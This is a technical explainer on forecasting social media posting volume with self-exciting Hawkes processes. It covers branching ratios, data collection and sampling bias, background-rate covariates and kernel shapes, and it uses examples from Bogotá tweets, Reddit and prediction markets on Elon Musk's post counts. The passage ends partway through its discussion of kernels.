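# Forecasting social media posting volume with self-exciting Hawkes processes

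## Posting volume and the self-exciting model

A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced it in 1971. Seismologists have long used it for earthquakes and their aftershocks, and since about 2008 researchers have also applied it to online activity, where a post draws replies and reposts that draw more of their own. One use is forecasting posting volume, the number of posts, reposts, replies or comments that a topic, account or community will produce in a given period, usually an hour or a day. The same model is also used for the different task of forecasting how far a single post will spread.

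### Who wants the forecast

City authorities mostly learn how safe residents feel from surveys conducted once or twice a year. Pulido and Gómez (2024), in *Predicting Tweet Posting Behavior on Citizen Security*, looked for a faster measure on Twitter (now X). They collected 1.7 million tweets from Bogotá between March 2019 and April 2020, picked out those about security, and built a Hawkes model to forecast the hourly number of such tweets and retweets. The model also accounts for the time of day, the day of the week, street protests and football matches. The forecasts are meant to give planners time to act before a wave of anxious posts arrives. Tweets may not measure fear of crime well, but anyone can check the forecasts against the actual hourly counts.

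*Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries* (Ng, Mubang and colleagues, 2022) grew out of SocialSim, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It forecasts activity on political topics on Twitter and YouTube for each hour of the coming week, which makes 168 values per topic. An analyst might use these forecasts to see which topics will draw more users. They could also help detect unusual behaviour, such as a coordinated information operation or a pump-and-dump scheme (talking up an asset in order to sell it), by providing an estimate of ordinary activity for comparison.

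Gamblers also want forecasts of posting volume. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a single week. Such markets still run, and Macro Markets, a site that relays prices from the exchange Polymarket, listed one for 27 November to 4 December 2026, split into ranges of 20 posts. On the last day, every range below 340 had already settled as "No", and the price of the range from 340 to 359 implied a probability of 86%. A bettor in this market needs a probability for each range, so the spread of the forecast matters as much as its average.

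### Events in time and the Poisson process

The data are a list of post times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The counting process N(t) is the number of posts up to time t, so it goes up by one at every post. Posting volume between times a and b is N(b) − N(a).

The intensity, written λ(t), is the expected number of events per unit of time at t, given everything that has happened so far. Formally, it is the probability of an event in a very short interval after t, divided by the length of that interval. If the intensity is 10 posts an hour, the chance that a post arrives in the next six seconds is about 1 in 60.

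The simplest model is the Poisson process, which keeps the intensity λ constant. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) starts with this model and builds up to the Hawkes process. In a Poisson process, the gaps between events are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, so at 10 posts an hour the average gap is six minutes. The process is also memoryless, so someone who has waited twenty minutes without seeing a post should still expect to wait six more. The number of posts in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 10, the standard deviation is about 3.2, and an hour with more than 20 posts should occur about once every 26 days.

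A non-homogeneous Poisson process has a rate λ(t) that varies with time, so it can model daily and weekly rhythms. For example, the rate can be high at midday and low before dawn, when most people are asleep. But the rate is still fixed in advance, so the model assumes that a post at 12:01 doesn't change the chance of a post at 12:02. This assumption is false on a platform where people reply to each other.

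Reddit, a site of discussion boards, records which earlier item each comment answers, so its data show how much activity responds to earlier activity. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (Meagher and Friel, 2025) examines everything on the board r/ireland from 1 April to 12 May 2019. The 38,616 posts and their comments came to 117,787 items, so about two thirds of the activity was direct responses to earlier items. Activity peaked around 12:30 and was lowest between 04:00 and 06:00. A posting rate that depends only on the time of day would reproduce this daily rhythm, but not the way comments cluster on some posts. In one half-hour on 15 April, users submitted 19 posts, of which 11 got no reply, while the largest discussion reached 12 items.

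A Poisson process is sometimes an adequate description. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, studied daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months and found that about 90% either had little activity or statistically fitted a Poisson process. The remaining 10% had bursts with long tails. Views are not posts, but a quiet account or a minor topic may well resemble the 90%, in which case a self-exciting model would add nothing.

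### The Hawkes intensity

Hawkes let the past into the rate. In its basic form the intensity is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ), with the sum running over all events i that happened before t.

The first term, μ, is the background rate, the part of the intensity that does not depend on past events. It covers posts that people would have written anyway or that something outside the data prompted. *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) notes in its description of the standard model that the background rate is often a function of time, to absorb seasonality and trends that do not come from self-excitation. Covariates such as protests also enter the model through μ.

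The kernel φ gives the amount that one event adds to the intensity after a delay of t − tᵢ. It is never negative, and in most applications it shrinks as the delay grows. The contributions add up, so ten posts of the same age raise the rate ten times as much as one. Some variants give each event a mark, such as the author's follower count, so that a post from a prominent account adds more.

Suppose, for example, that the background rate is 4 posts an hour and each post adds 1.2 posts an hour to the intensity, an effect that then halves about every 21 minutes. After a quiet spell, posts arrive at 12:00, 12:05 and 12:10. Just after the third, the intensity is 4 plus what remains of the three contributions (0.86, 1.02 and the full 1.2), or about 7.1 posts an hour. If nobody posts for the next hour, it falls to 4.4, but any new post raises it again. The intensity is therefore random, and two runs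 of the same model from the same starting point can produce very different numbers of posts.

Background events are "spontaneous" only in the sense that no earlier event in the data triggered them. In the Bogotá model, original tweets are the background and retweets are the triggered part, so if a hundred people each write their own tweet about the same robbery, all hundred tweets count as spontaneous.

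### Families of posts

The same process has a second description, which is easier to reason with. In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, showed that every stationary self-exciting process with finite intensity can be drawn as a collection of family trees. (Stationary means that its statistical behaviour does not drift over time.) The construction goes like this:

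1. Spontaneous events arrive as a Poisson process with rate μ. The literature calls them immigrants.
2. Each immigrant starts a Poisson stream of its own, with a rate that follows the kernel φ from the moment of its arrival. The events in that stream are its offspring.
3. Each of the offspring starts a stream in the same way, and so on down the generations.
4. Lay all the streams over one another on a single time line and rub out the family ties.

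The result is a Hawkes process because the rates of independent Poisson streams add. At any moment, the total rate is μ from the immigrants plus φ(t − tᵢ) from each earlier event, which is the formula above.

Links between posts are visible on Reddit but not in most data. An analyst with only timestamps can only estimate the probability that a post was spontaneous or triggered by a particular earlier post. In the small example, a post that arrives just after 12:10 has a 4/7.1, or 56%, probability of being spontaneous. The remaining probability is divided among the three earlier posts in proportion to what each contributes to the posting rate at that moment.

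The size of the families depends on the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. It equals the area under the kernel, n = ∫ φ(s) ds, over all delays s ≥ 0. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* that the kernel can be written as n times a probability density, which separates how many offspring an event has from when they arrive. In the example, n is 0.6.

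Now count a family. One immigrant has on average n children. Each of these has n children, which makes n² grandchildren, then n³ in the next generation. The average size of the whole family, founder included, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n),

provided n is below 1. Immigrants arrive at rate μ and each brings a family of that size, so the long-run mean rate of events is

mean rate = μ/(1 − n).

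Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, derived the same result without the trees, which came three years later. He assumed that the process was stationary, with a constant average intensity m. Past events then occurred at the average rate m and each contributes n in total, so averaging both sides of the intensity formula gives m = μ + nm, and therefore m = μ/(1 − n).

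With 4 spontaneous posts an hour and a branching ratio of n = 0.6, the mean is 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10 posts an hour. These comprise 4 spontaneous posts, 2.4 direct responses, 1.44 responses to those, 0.86 in the next generation, and so on, with the triggered posts summing to 6. The triggered share of all posts is always n, here 60%.

The division by 1 − n makes the mean very sensitive when n is large. With a background rate of 4 posts an hour, the mean is 20 at n = 0.8, 40 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.92, so a small error in a high branching ratio causes a large error in volume. At n = 1 the formula breaks down. Above 1 the process is supercritical, meaning each generation is on average larger than the one before, and activity grows until something changes. Laub and colleagues give n < 1 as the necessary and sufficient condition for the process to be stationary with a finite mean.

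In the r/ireland data, each item drew 0.67 replies on average, so a family should have 1/(1 − 0.67), or about 3, members. The observed average is 117,787 items divided by 38,616 posts, or 3.05. This match doesn't test the model, because it holds for any complete set of reply trees. The distribution of replies across items does test it, and the basic model fits that less well. It implies that the number of direct replies to an item follows a Poisson distribution, but Meagher and Friel found a heavy tail, in which a few items drew many replies and most drew few or none. They reworked the model to allow for this.

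Even the basic version gives far more variable totals than a Poisson process does. Hawkes worked out how events at different times correlate when the kernel decays exponentially. His result implies that over long windows the variance of the count is about 1/(1 − n)² times the mean, or 6.25 times the mean for n = 0.6. For a full day at 10 posts an hour, the mean is 240 posts, and the standard deviation is about 15 posts under a Poisson process and about 38 under the Hawkes process of the example. Anyone using the Poisson figure to price ranges of 20 posts would assign far too much probability to the ranges near the mean.

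### Where the model came from

In *A personal history of Hawkes processes* (Hawkes and Chen, 2021), Hawkes recalled that his motivation for devising the process was "purely mathematical". His doctoral supervisor, Maurice Bartlett, had developed a way of analysing point processes by their spectrum, and Hawkes wanted a new model to try it on. He denied that he had devised the process to describe earthquakes, a claim that Ng and colleagues and many others repeat. In the 1971 paper, he suggested epidemics as a possible use, since each case makes further cases more likely, and also mentioned computer failures and the firing of neurons. He later set a doctoral student, L. Adamopoulos, to work on seismic data, and their joint paper was the first practical application. Hawkes thought it not particularly good, since neither of them knew much about earthquakes, but seismologists saw the possibilities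 and developed the idea into epidemic-type aftershock sequence models.

Hawkes also showed in the 1971 paper that a process whose rate varies randomly for outside reasons, with no event triggering another, can have exactly the same covariances as a self-exciting one. An analysis that relies on covariances therefore cannot distinguish the two, which is a problem for interpreting n as a measure of contagion on social media.

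For a long time, few people outside seismology took notice. By Hawkes's count, the paper was cited about 1.5 times a year over its first three decades and about 200 times a year by 2021. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics obituary, *Alan Hawkes* (2024), dates the wider interest to the preceding 15 to 20 years. Hawkes named limited computing power and the scarcity of accurate data as the main early difficulties. Websites that log every click and post to the second have since removed the shortage of data.

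Crane and Sornette's 2008 paper is an early application of a self-exciting model to YouTube views. In the model, each view of a video can lead other people to view it later, with waiting times that follow a power law. The model predicts that views fall fastest after a peak when an outside event, such as a newspaper mention, caused the burst and few viewers passed the video on. They fall more slowly when an outside event caused the burst and viewers did pass the video on, and slowest when the burst grew by word of mouth. A single parameter sets all three rates of decline, and the most common rates in the data matched the predictions.

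Mitchell and Cates (2009), in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions*, simulated hundreds of bursts from the same model, each starting with 5,000 views, and measured how fast they decayed. The simulated bursts fell into the predicted groups, but the decay speeds of the real videos varied much more than chance variation within the model could explain, even when the simulation let waiting habits differ from one event to the next. So a Hawkes process could describe the typical burst correctly and still misdescribe many individual ones.

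Retweets were an obvious next target, since each one has a timestamp and an author with a known number of followers. *SEISMIC* (2015), which presents a self-exciting model for predicting a tweet's popularity, cites both Hawkes's 1971 paper and the statistical work on earthquakes that grew out of it. Models of this kind follow a single family, one tweet and its retweets, so the background rate is zero after the first tweet, as Rizoiu and colleagues note. Forecasting the volume of a topic or an account requires a background rate, because new families keep starting at a rate that changes with the hour and the news. The forecast has to estimate both that rate and the size of the families accurately.

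## Choosing what to count and preparing the data

Both estimates depend on which posts go into the data, so the work starts with a decision about what to count.

### A topic, a post or an account

Forecasters use the same model for three different targets, and a result for one of them often doesn't carry over to another.

To forecast posts on a topic, the analyst decides which posts belong to it, usually with a list of keywords, and a different list gives a different time series. Forecasting the reposts of a single post, as *SEISMIC* and similar models do, requires no such decision.

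The branching ratio for a topic mostly describes people responding to each other. The posts of one account come from one person or one office, so the account's branching ratio instead describes the tendency to post again soon after posting, while still at the keyboard. The data don't include other people's replies and reposts, so a high branching ratio for an account doesn't show that its posts prompt other people to post.

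The weekly markets on how often Elon Musk posts are a good example of an account forecast because they come with a written definition of what counts as a post. The ten high-volume Polymarket events that Pew Research Center (2026) chose to study include the market on Musk's tweets from 27 February to 6 March 2026. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's markets, reproduces the rules for a week in October 2025. The week runs from noon to noon, US Eastern time. Original posts, quote posts and reposts count. Replies don't, except those that appear on his main feed. A deleted post counts if it stays up for about five minutes, long enough for an automatic tracker to record it. Orrery's *Elon Musk # tweets May 5* has the same rules for a week in May 2026, although by then the tracker was on Polymarket's own site.

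Counting everything Musk posted gives too high a number, because replies don't count toward the forecast total. It is better to leave replies out of the total but keep them in the history as events that can trigger others, since a run of replies shows that he is online and makes a countable post more likely. Hawkes's 1971 paper covered this kind of model, in which several streams of events excite one another.

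A bettor is trying to predict the tracker's figure, which can differ from the number of posts visible on X. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reports that, on Polymarket in general, a group of anonymous crypto traders also sometimes settles the outcome.

### Exact times, counts or a sample

Ideally, the data include the exact time of every post, but many analysts have only binned counts (posts per hour or per day), which omit the order of posts within each interval. In the running example, where a post's effect halves about every 21 minutes, 57% of direct responses fall in the same clock hour as the post that triggered them, but under 2% fall in the same minute. Coarse bins can bias the parameter estimates if the fitting method ignores these same-bin responses.

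X sells both counts and individual posts. According to X's *Post Counts*, a developer can request the number of posts that match a query per minute, hour or day, back to 2006. Each response covers up to 31 days at any of these resolutions, so a year takes 12 requests. In mid-2026 X charged one cent per request for the full archive, so a year of counts cost 12 cents, whether by the minute or by the day. Reading a post cost half a cent, so a collection the size of the Bogotá one, 1.7 million tweets, would cost $8,500. But counts come without authors, follower numbers or reply links, so they cannot be used to fit a model with marks.

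### What the platforms provide in 2026

X moved its API, the interface through which programs request data, to pay-per-use pricing in April 2026, according to Duong (2026), *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. The old system had two flat-rate plans, at $200 and $5,000. X now caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million post reads a month, and anyone who needs more must buy an Enterprise plan. Enterprise customers can also get X's full stream of public posts, or random samples of 1% and 10%.

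European law offers researchers a cheaper route to the data. In *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that X would give eligible researchers free access to public data and lift its contractual ban on their scraping it. X has until mid-January 2027 to do so. However, the European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to use the data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. Someone forecasting post counts to place bets would not qualify, though a researcher studying coordinated campaigns might.

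Reddit's interface is free for non-commercial research. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment by a Brazilian research group, found that searches can't be limited to a range of dates and that identical queries returned different totals depending on how the results were sorted. Keyword search totals are therefore not a reliable measure of volume. A complete archive of chosen communities works better. Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit* describes one with 6.7 million submissions and more than 131 million comments from 593 Australian communities, although the aggregate data open to researchers stop at January 2025. Reddit is also building a programme for academics, which has dozens of participants according to OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing*.

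The research interfaces of TikTok and Instagram omit many posts. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes an audit that used automated accounts to record posts the two platforms showed to users, then requested the same posts through the research interfaces. The audit retrieved about 75% of them on TikTok and 50% on Instagram. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute most of the Instagram loss to a minimum follower count, which alone excluded 49% of the posts. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that TikTok's interface consistently left out advertisements and the company's own videos, including one by its chief executive with more than 30 million views.

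### How missing posts distort the data

Multiplying the number of posts in a 10% random sample by ten recovers the expected volume, but sampling distorts bursts and breaks links between posts. On average, nine out of ten triggered posts in the sample appear without the post that triggered them, so a model has to attribute them to something else, often the background.

The index of dispersion shows how much burstiness survives. It is the variance of the counts in equal windows divided by their mean, and it equals 1 for a Poisson process. If the complete data have an index of D, a random sample that keeps a share p of posts has

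D in the sample = 1 + p(D − 1).

The running example has a branching ratio of 0.6, so D is 6.25 over long windows. The last column below gives the branching ratio at which a Hawkes model would produce the sample's dispersion.

| Share of posts in the data | Index of dispersion | Branching ratio that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 3.63 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.53 | 0.19 |
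| 1% | 1.05 | 0.03 |

In a 1% sample, a strongly self-exciting topic looks almost like a Poisson process. Scaling the sample up doesn't recover the lost clustering, and it adds noise. In the running example, multiplying the daily counts from a 10% sample by ten gives a standard deviation of about 60 posts, compared with 38 for the complete data.

Missing events can badly distort a fitted model's parameters. In *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025) simulated crimes in Bogotá from a Hawkes model with known parameters, removed some at random at rates that differed by district to imitate unreported crime, and fitted the standard model to the rest. The estimated background parameter was about 4.5 instead of 100. The estimated triggering effect faded five times more slowly than the true one, and the fitted kernel implies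 a branching ratio of about 0.27, against 0.94 in the simulation. The paper corrects for this by simulating the losses as well and adjusting the parameters until the simulated incomplete records resemble the real ones.

Posts missing from social media data are rarely missing at random. A stream with a rate cap drops posts only when traffic is heavy, so it undercounts the peaks that a forecaster cares about. Twitter's old stream reported how many tweets it had withheld, and those counts were accurate enough to correct the totals.

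The older a post is, the more likely it is to have been deleted. Bekavac and Palmieri found that between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and about twice that share of political ones. Suppose a fifth of posts disappear in their first month. An analyst who downloads a whole year today will then see volume rise by a quarter towards the end, even if the posting rate was constant. Collecting every post at the same age, for example one day after it appeared, avoids this. X's own figures can also disagree, because X removes some posts from search results but still includes them in its counts.

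Keyword filters lose responses more often than original posts. A post that mentions a "robbery" may get the reply "Which street?", which the filter drops because it contains no keyword. If a later reply mentions the robbery, it enters the data without its parent and looks spontaneous. Analysts also have to decide whether to include reposts. The sample query in X's documentation excludes them, and using it for the Bogotá model would remove all the triggered posts from the data.

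A topic classifier, a program that labels each post as on or off topic, also adds false positives. Suppose a city produces 100,000 posts a day, 2,000 of them about security, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 2,780 posts, 980 of them off topic. If security posts triple to 6,000 while other traffic stays the same, the count rises to 6,380, an increase of only 2.3 times. The false positives also follow the city's daily posting rhythm and become part of the estimated background rate. Hand-labelling a few hundred posts from both quiet and busy days shows whether the error rates hold steady.

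### Checks to run before fitting

The simplest check is a plot of average volume by hour of the day and by day of the week. Time zones often cause trouble here. X returns its counts in Universal Time, Musk's market week starts at noon Eastern, and clock changes move a daily peak by an hour twice a year. An unexplained dip at the same hour every day may come from people sleeping or from a collection script restarting.

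The next step is to compute the index of dispersion. In *Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks*, Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2025) did this for 111 Facebook influencers, including magazines and companies, who posted mainly about chess, cars or science. Their data cover nearly 2 million posts from January 2014 to May 2024. The index for weekly counts was typically much larger than 1.

A high index doesn't prove self-excitation, though, because posting habits drift over ten years and drift alone raises the variance. Galante and colleagues also found that influencers posted faster when they were more popular, using a measure of popularity that rises with likes on earlier posts and fades over months. This is a form of feedback, but it is much slower than one post prompting another within the hour.

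The daily cycle can have the same effect on hourly counts. A Poisson process with a rate of 18 posts an hour by day and 2 by night, for twelve hours each, has an index of 7.4 without any triggering. Weekly totals avoid this problem because every week contains the same hours, but they leave few data points. With 26 weeks, the index of a true Poisson process varies by about 0.28 either way by chance, so a value of 1.3 could easily be chance, while 5 would be strong evidence against a Poisson process.

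The last thing to check for is a change in the average posting rate, which usually shows up in a plot of weekly totals. Musk's market for 5 to 12 June 2026 resolved to the range of 220 to 239 posts, according to Struct. For the week that ended on 4 December, Macro Markets had ruled out everything below 340. If his average were still about 230 posts a week, a total of 340 would be seven standard deviations above it under a Poisson model, and nearly three even with a dispersion index of 6.25. It is more likely that his habits changed.

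An analyst who misses a shift in the average posting rate will mistake it for self-excitation. If weekly counts are Poisson with a mean of 230 for half a year and 350 for the next half, their variance-to-mean ratio over the year is about 13. A Hawkes model would need a branching ratio near 0.73 to reproduce that. Some jumps come from changes in measurement, so it helps to check the platform's change log first. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that Meta has changed its definition of publicly available content three times since it launched its research interface.

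### How far back to train

Adding older data makes the estimates more precise only if the old weeks resemble the new ones. In early 2017, Vafa wanted to bet on how often Donald Trump would tweet in a week. *Tweet Counts as Poisson Processes* describes how he looked at Trump's last 1,800 tweets, saw that the weekly rate had dropped sharply after the November election, and discarded the tweets from before the election. The remaining weeks averaged 64.7 tweets. With nine tweets already posted in the week he was betting on, his Poisson model gave a 33% probability to a total of 35 to 39 and 31% to a total of 40 to 44. Trump posted 44. When Vafa trained on only the latest week, every estimate came within six percentage points of the market price, which suggests that the traders gave recent weeks more weight than he did.

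Using a short window of data increases forecast error less than one might expect. Suppose an account now averages 350 posts a week, with an index of dispersion of 6.25 and independent weeks. Forecasting with the average of the last four weeks gives a typical error of about 52 posts, compared with about 49 for twelve comparable weeks. But if eight of those twelve weeks come from an earlier period that averaged 230 posts, the forecast is 80 posts too low and the typical error nearly doubles, to about 94.

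It is reasonable to start the window just after the last clear change in posting level and to require at least four full weeks, so that each weekday appears several times. If the change is too recent for that, the analyst can estimate the daily cycle and the kernel from a longer period and only the overall level from the latest weeks. This assumes that the rhythm of posting stayed the same when the level changed, which the analyst can check by plotting the hourly profile before and after the change. If no change is visible, the analyst can choose between windows of different lengths, such as eight and thirty weeks, by forecasting past weeks with each and comparing the errors.

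## Specifying the background rate, the covariates and the triggering

After choosing the data, the analyst writes down a formula for the intensity. A general version is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ nᵢ g(t − tᵢ),

with the sum running over all earlier posts i. Here μ(t) is the background rate, nᵢ is the average number of direct responses to post i, and g is a probability density that spreads those responses over time. The basic model holds μ constant and gives every post the same n. Each refinement adds parameters, and a few weeks of data can support only a limited number of them.

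### The background rate

A constant background rate needs one parameter. It may be enough for weekly totals, but hourly forecasts need a daily rhythm.

The simplest way to add a daily cycle to the background rate is with a table of hourly shares. *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023), a study of incident records, computed the share of events in each hour of the day and treated the 24 shares as fixed. That left one background parameter to estimate for each ward. This form predicted better than the alternatives the study tried.

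The drawback is that the shares describe all events, while μ(t) should describe only the spontaneous ones. Triggered posts arrive later than the posts that prompt them, so total activity is a delayed and flattened copy of the background. The running example has a branching ratio of 0.6 and an effect that halves every 21 minutes. If its background follows a smooth daily wave, total activity peaks about 43 minutes after the background, and its relative swing is only 4% smaller. But with a branching ratio of 0.65 and an average delay of three hours, total activity peaks nearly two hours late and its relative swing is about half as large. Using hourly shares for μ(t) would then make the background much too flat.

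A second option is to build the rhythm from harmonics, which are sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles per day. Each frequency needs two parameters. A single daily wave puts the peak and the trough exactly 12 hours apart, which doesn't suit r/ireland, where activity was lowest around 05:00 and highest around 12:30. Meagher and Friel found two main frequencies in their hourly counts, one cycle and two cycles a day. A sum of these two waves can rise quickly in the morning and fall slowly in the evening, but it can also drop below zero, which a rate cannot do.

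The log-linear form avoids negative rates by putting everything inside an exponential:

μ(t) = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + …), or exp(b·x(t)) for short.

The x's are covariates, and they can include the sine and cosine waves. *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) uses this form, and tests it on simulated data with

log μ(t) = −1.3 + 1.2 sin(2πt/24) + 0.05 cos(2πt/24).

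This background rate ranges from 0.08 to 0.91 events an hour, and one coefficient accounts for most of that elevenfold difference. The cosine term changes the rate by at most 5%, and the fitting method correctly identified it as negligible.

In a log-linear model, the covariates' effects multiply. If a football match doubles the background rate, it adds 8 posts an hour on an evening when the rate would have been 8, and 1 post an hour at night when the rate would have been 1. That seems right for a local audience asleep at night, but it is wrong for a match that people on another continent are watching, so the analyst needs a separate coefficient for night matches.

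*Group Network Hawkes Process* (2020) models the daily rhythm of social media posting more flexibly, using periodic splines, which are smooth curve segments that repeat every 24 hours. With splines, the modeler doesn't have to assume the number or position of the peaks, but fitting them takes more data than fitting two pairs of waves.

### Days of the week

Pulido and Gómez coded the day of the week as one number from 0 to 6 for Bogotá. In a log-linear model, this gives the day a single coefficient b, which multiplies the rate by the same factor, exp(b), from each day to the next. The rate must therefore rise or fall all week, then jump back at midnight when the numbering restarts.

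Suppose a topic gets 100 posts on each weekday and 60 each on Saturday and Sunday. The table gives the single-number model's best fit for two ways of numbering the days, with the daily counts treated as Poisson.

| Day | True average | Fit with Monday as 0 | Fit with Sunday as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 111 | 89 |
| Tuesday | 100 | 103 | 89 |
| Wednesday | 100 | 95 | 89 |
| Thursday | 100 | 87 | 89 |
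| Friday | 100 | 81 | 89 |
| Saturday | 60 | 74 | 89 |
| Sunday | 60 | 69 | 89 |

The forecast depends on which day is numbered 0, though that choice is arbitrary and shouldn't matter. With Monday as 0, the model underestimates Friday by 19% and overestimates Saturday by 24%. With Sunday as 0, the pattern is symmetrical around the middle of the week, so the best slope is zero and the forecast has no weekend effect.

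Separate indicators for the days of the week solve the problem. Each indicator is a variable that equals 1 on its own day and 0 on the others, and six are enough because the constant b₀ covers the seventh day. Weekly patterns can be irregular. *A non-parametric Hawkes process model of primary and secondary accidents* (2020) found that, over a year of accidents on a British motorway, the background rate was slightly higher on Thursdays and Fridays and lowest on Tuesdays and Saturdays, which no steady rise or fall across the week can reproduce.

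Weekly harmonics are an alternative to day-of-week indicators. Waves with periods of 7, 3.5 and 2⅓ days have six coefficients, the same number as the indicators, and can match any seven daily levels. They change smoothly instead of jumping at midnight. Keeping only the seven-day wave removes four coefficients but allows just one smooth rise and fall per week.

*Estimating Product Cannibalisation in Wholesale using Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Inhibition* (2022) uses a factor for each weekday, a factor for each month and a separate constant rate for 24 to 27 December. Monthly factors make sense only with more than a year of data. Otherwise each month appears only once, and the model can't distinguish its factor from a drift in the posting level or a single busy week.

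Saturday's hourly profile usually differs from Tuesday's as well. A separate level for each of the week's 168 hours would capture this, but four weeks of the running example contain only about 40 posts for each of those hours. Because posts cluster, each estimated level would typically be off by about 26%. If all days share one hourly profile, each hour of the day has 28 observations and the error drops to about 10%. One profile for weekdays and another for weekends is a reasonable compromise.

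### Covariates in the background or in the triggering

A covariate can change how many new posts people write or how strongly they respond to existing posts. Breaking news belongs in the background rate because it mostly affects the number of new posts, by prompting people who have seen nothing about it on the platform. The hour of the day affects both, because people start more discussions at noon and also answer more of them.

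A forecaster who puts the covariate in the wrong place can predict the right average but a badly wrong range. Suppose something raises the running example from 10 posts an hour to 20 for a whole day. Doubling the background rate from 4 to 8 would do this, and so would raising the branching ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. Both give an average of 480 posts for the day, but by the long-window formula the standard deviation is about 55 if the background rate doubled and about 110 if the branching ratio rose.

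On r/ireland, the triggering depended on the time of day. Items submitted around 11:00 drew more than 0.75 direct replies on average, and items submitted overnight drew the fewest. Replies to items from early afternoon fell off roughly exponentially with time, while replies to items from just after midnight came in two waves, one soon afterwards and another between 08:00 and 10:00, when people were awake again.

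To reproduce this, Meagher and Friel multiplied the triggering by an activity level that depends on the time of the reply:

rate of replies to item i at time t = νᵢ α(t) g(t − tᵢ).

Here νᵢ is the item's own tendency to draw replies, and α(t) is a daily cycle that averages 1. A post made at 01:00 gets few replies at 05:00 because α is low then, but part of its effect lasts until the morning, when α is high. The fitted α was above average from 09:00 to 16:00, peaked between 10:00 and 12:00, and was lowest between 04:00 and 06:00. Under the model, a post made between 04:00 and 12:00 leads to a discussion of about 4 items, counting the post itself, compared with about 2.5 for a post made between 15:00 and 02:00.

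The factor could instead depend on when the original post appeared. In *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter*, Chen and Tan (2018) let a retweet's branching ratio shrink with the time since the original tweet. This changes how many responses a retweet gets but not how they are spread over time, so it couldn't produce the second wave at breakfast. The advantage is that each retweet's branching ratio is fixed when it appears and doesn't depend on what happens later.

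Meagher and Friel found very strong evidence for the daily rhythm on r/ireland. They fitted five models to 2,017 discussions and compared how probable the data were under each. Adding the daily rhythm term α(t) raised the logarithm of that probability by 331, where a difference of 2.3 counts as strong evidence.

Their model takes the times of new posts as given and describes only the comments. To forecast the board's total volume, it would also need a background rate with its own daily cycle.

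### Covariates that need their own forecast

A model with covariates can forecast only as far ahead as their values are known or can be forecast. The hour, the weekday, public holidays and football fixtures are known weeks in advance, but protests, weather and breaking news have to be forecast separately.

Researchers often test models with the true future values of the covariates, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they would be in practice. For example, *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* forecasts when an apple fungus releases spores over 48-hour windows, treating the weather in each window as known, and notes that a real user would have to substitute weather forecasts. The equivalent test for posts about protests would assume that the forecaster already knows whether a protest will take place.

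When a covariate's future value is uncertain, the forecast should be a mixture over its possible values. Suppose a protest would triple the background rate and has a 30% chance of happening. The expected background rate is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times normal. Setting the protest covariate to 0.3 in the exponential, instead of 0 or 1, gives only 3^0.3 ≈ 1.39 times normal. Even 1.6 is a poor single forecast, because the background rate will be either normal or three times normal. The mixture combines a forecast with the protest, weighted 30%, and a forecast without it, weighted 70%.

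The training data should also record each covariate in the form forecasters will have on the day of the forecast. If they will know only that organisers have announced a march, the training variable should be "march announced" and should include announced marches that did not take place. A variable for "march took place" would have a larger coefficient, and applying it to every announcement would overestimate volume.

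Analysts can also add too many covariates. If a model includes a dozen special events that each occurred only two or three times in the training period, their coefficients will mostly reflect what else happened on those days. To avoid this, the spore study used a prior distribution that pulls a coefficient towards zero unless the data clearly support an effect. It treated an effect as irrelevant if a typical change in the covariate altered the background rate by less than about 10%, and kept four of nine weather variables: leaf wetness, brightness, humidity and air pressure.

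### The shape of the kernel

The kernel determines how long a burst lasts. Rizoiu and colleagues describe the two usual choices. With an exponential density, g(s) = βe^(−βs), the remaining effect of a post shrinks by the same proportion every minute. With a power-law density, proportional to (s + c)^−(1+θ), the effect drops quickly at first and then more slowly, so some responses arrive days later.

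The best-known kernel for social media comes from *SEISMIC*, which measured how quickly people retweeted in October 2011. The density is flat for the first five minutes and then follows a power law:

g(s) = 0.000649 per second, for s up to 300 seconds,

g(s) = 0.000649 × (s/300)^−1.242 per second, for s above 300 seconds.

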